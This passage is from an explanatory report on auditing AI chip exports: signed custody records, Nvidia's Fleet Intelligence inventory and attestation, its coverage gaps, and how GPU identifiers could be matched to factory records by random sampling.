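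When a chip goes missing, inspectors can start with the last firm that signed for it. Forging that firm's signature requires its key, and if the packager's entry is part of a published root, nobody can remove the start of the chain without being detected. This is an improvement over shipping papers, which smugglers have falsified.

A firm can sign a false statement. A distributor and a shell company could both sign a statement that 500 chips had arrived in Malaysia, then send the chips to China. The signatures would be genuine, so inspectors would discover the lie only when they asked to see the chips. They would have the signed statement as evidence, though the shell company might already have disappeared.

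### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is the closest thing to a working inventory of identified AI chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said in the press release that customers can use the software to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits" (quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*).

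Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool for data-centre managers, not for this purpose, and in May Nvidia (2026) still presented it mainly as a way to spot overheating, faults and idle GPUs. By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. The later announcement goes further, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are.

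According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the data-centre operator enrols each machine by installing a small program called an agent and registering it with a code from Nvidia's website. The agent sends data about the machine's GPUs to Nvidia's cloud. On newer chips, it also collects evidence signed with the GPU's own certificate, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. The service repeats this check daily or when the operator asks.

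Its coverage is small for a chip balance. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* gives Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang's totals up to October 2025 came to 7 million Hopper and Blackwell packages, and 100,000 is about 1.4 per cent of that. The new requirement will raise the share, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which own many of Nvidia's chips.

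The system also can't detect machines the operator never enrolled. An operator with 10,000 GPUs could enrol 9,000 and send the other 1,000 to China, and the inventory would look normal. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the inventory with Nvidia's sales to that customer. Nvidia can do that most easily. It says it will keep carrying out "post-shipment verifications" at customer sites (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

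Even on an enrolled machine, a chip can be missing from the data. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation describe a fix for servers in which the driver can't detect one of the GPUs. The agent previously failed to send the initial data from these servers, but it now reports the GPUs that are visible. If a server with eight GPUs reports only seven, the missing one could be broken or in another country.

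Nvidia's switches, which connect the GPUs in a server, might help an auditor find GPUs that are missing from the inventory. Nvidia's *nvSwitch Claims* lists an optional field for the identifiers of the links between a switch and its GPUs. If that field is filled in, the auditor could check the GPUs linked to the switch against the inventory.

A bigger gap is in attesting Hopper chips. Fleet Intelligence can list H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips, but in May it could attest only Blackwell chips and their successors. The chips in the $160 million smuggling case were H100s and H200s, and Hopper made up more than half of Huang's total. The limit seems to be in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip, since Nvidia's attestation service can check an H100. An inspector could probably use that service directly.

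The inventory may also have been deleted by the time an auditor needs it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an older version of the manual, gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. Auditors should therefore collect reports regularly. Nvidia can now sign these reports, so an auditor can tell whether an operator edited one after downloading it, but the signature doesn't show that the operator enrolled all its machines.

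### Matching Nvidia's inventory to factory records

Nvidia's *Get inventory report* lists the data that customers can download for each machine. Several of the fields identify individual GPUs, but none is for a lot, a wafer or a die position:

| Field | What it identifies | What an auditor would need to match it to the factory's records |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The circuit board, according to the nvidia-smi manual | The list of which package went onto which board, including repairs |
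| UUID | The GPU | A table from Nvidia |
| "Universal Entity Id" | The device that passed the security check | Probably Nvidia's list of certificates |
| GPU type | The model only | Not useful for individual chips |

The Universal Entity Id is the most promising identifier for proving a chip's identity, because it appears in the signed result of the security check. Nvidia's results follow an internet standard, RFC 9711, which requires this identifier to stay the same for the life of the device. But under the standard, recipients are supposed to treat it as a meaningless string of characters, so an auditor couldn't count on decoding a lot number from it.

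Duplicate serial numbers can come from bugs as well as fraud. Nvidia's release notes mention one such bug, now fixed, that affected GB200 GPUs. The GB200 has two GPUs on one board, so a shared board number may have been the cause. An auditor searching for cloned chips could easily have mistaken such a pair for evidence of fraud.

So the public documentation alone isn't enough to match Fleet Intelligence's identifiers to factory records. Nvidia could almost certainly match them, because it needs to trace faulty GPUs back to their dies and memory. For the invented chip, Nvidia's table would link module M-2207731 to package P31-000418, and the packager's genealogy record would link that package to wafer 13 of lot N7K42.

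Nvidia would have to share that table with the auditor and publish a root for it, so that it couldn't swap entries when a chip turned up in the wrong place. Inspectors could then pick 299 GPUs at random, read their ECIDs with Nvidia's factory equipment and check them against the table. If all 299 matched and the inspectors trusted the equipment, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the table's links were wrong.
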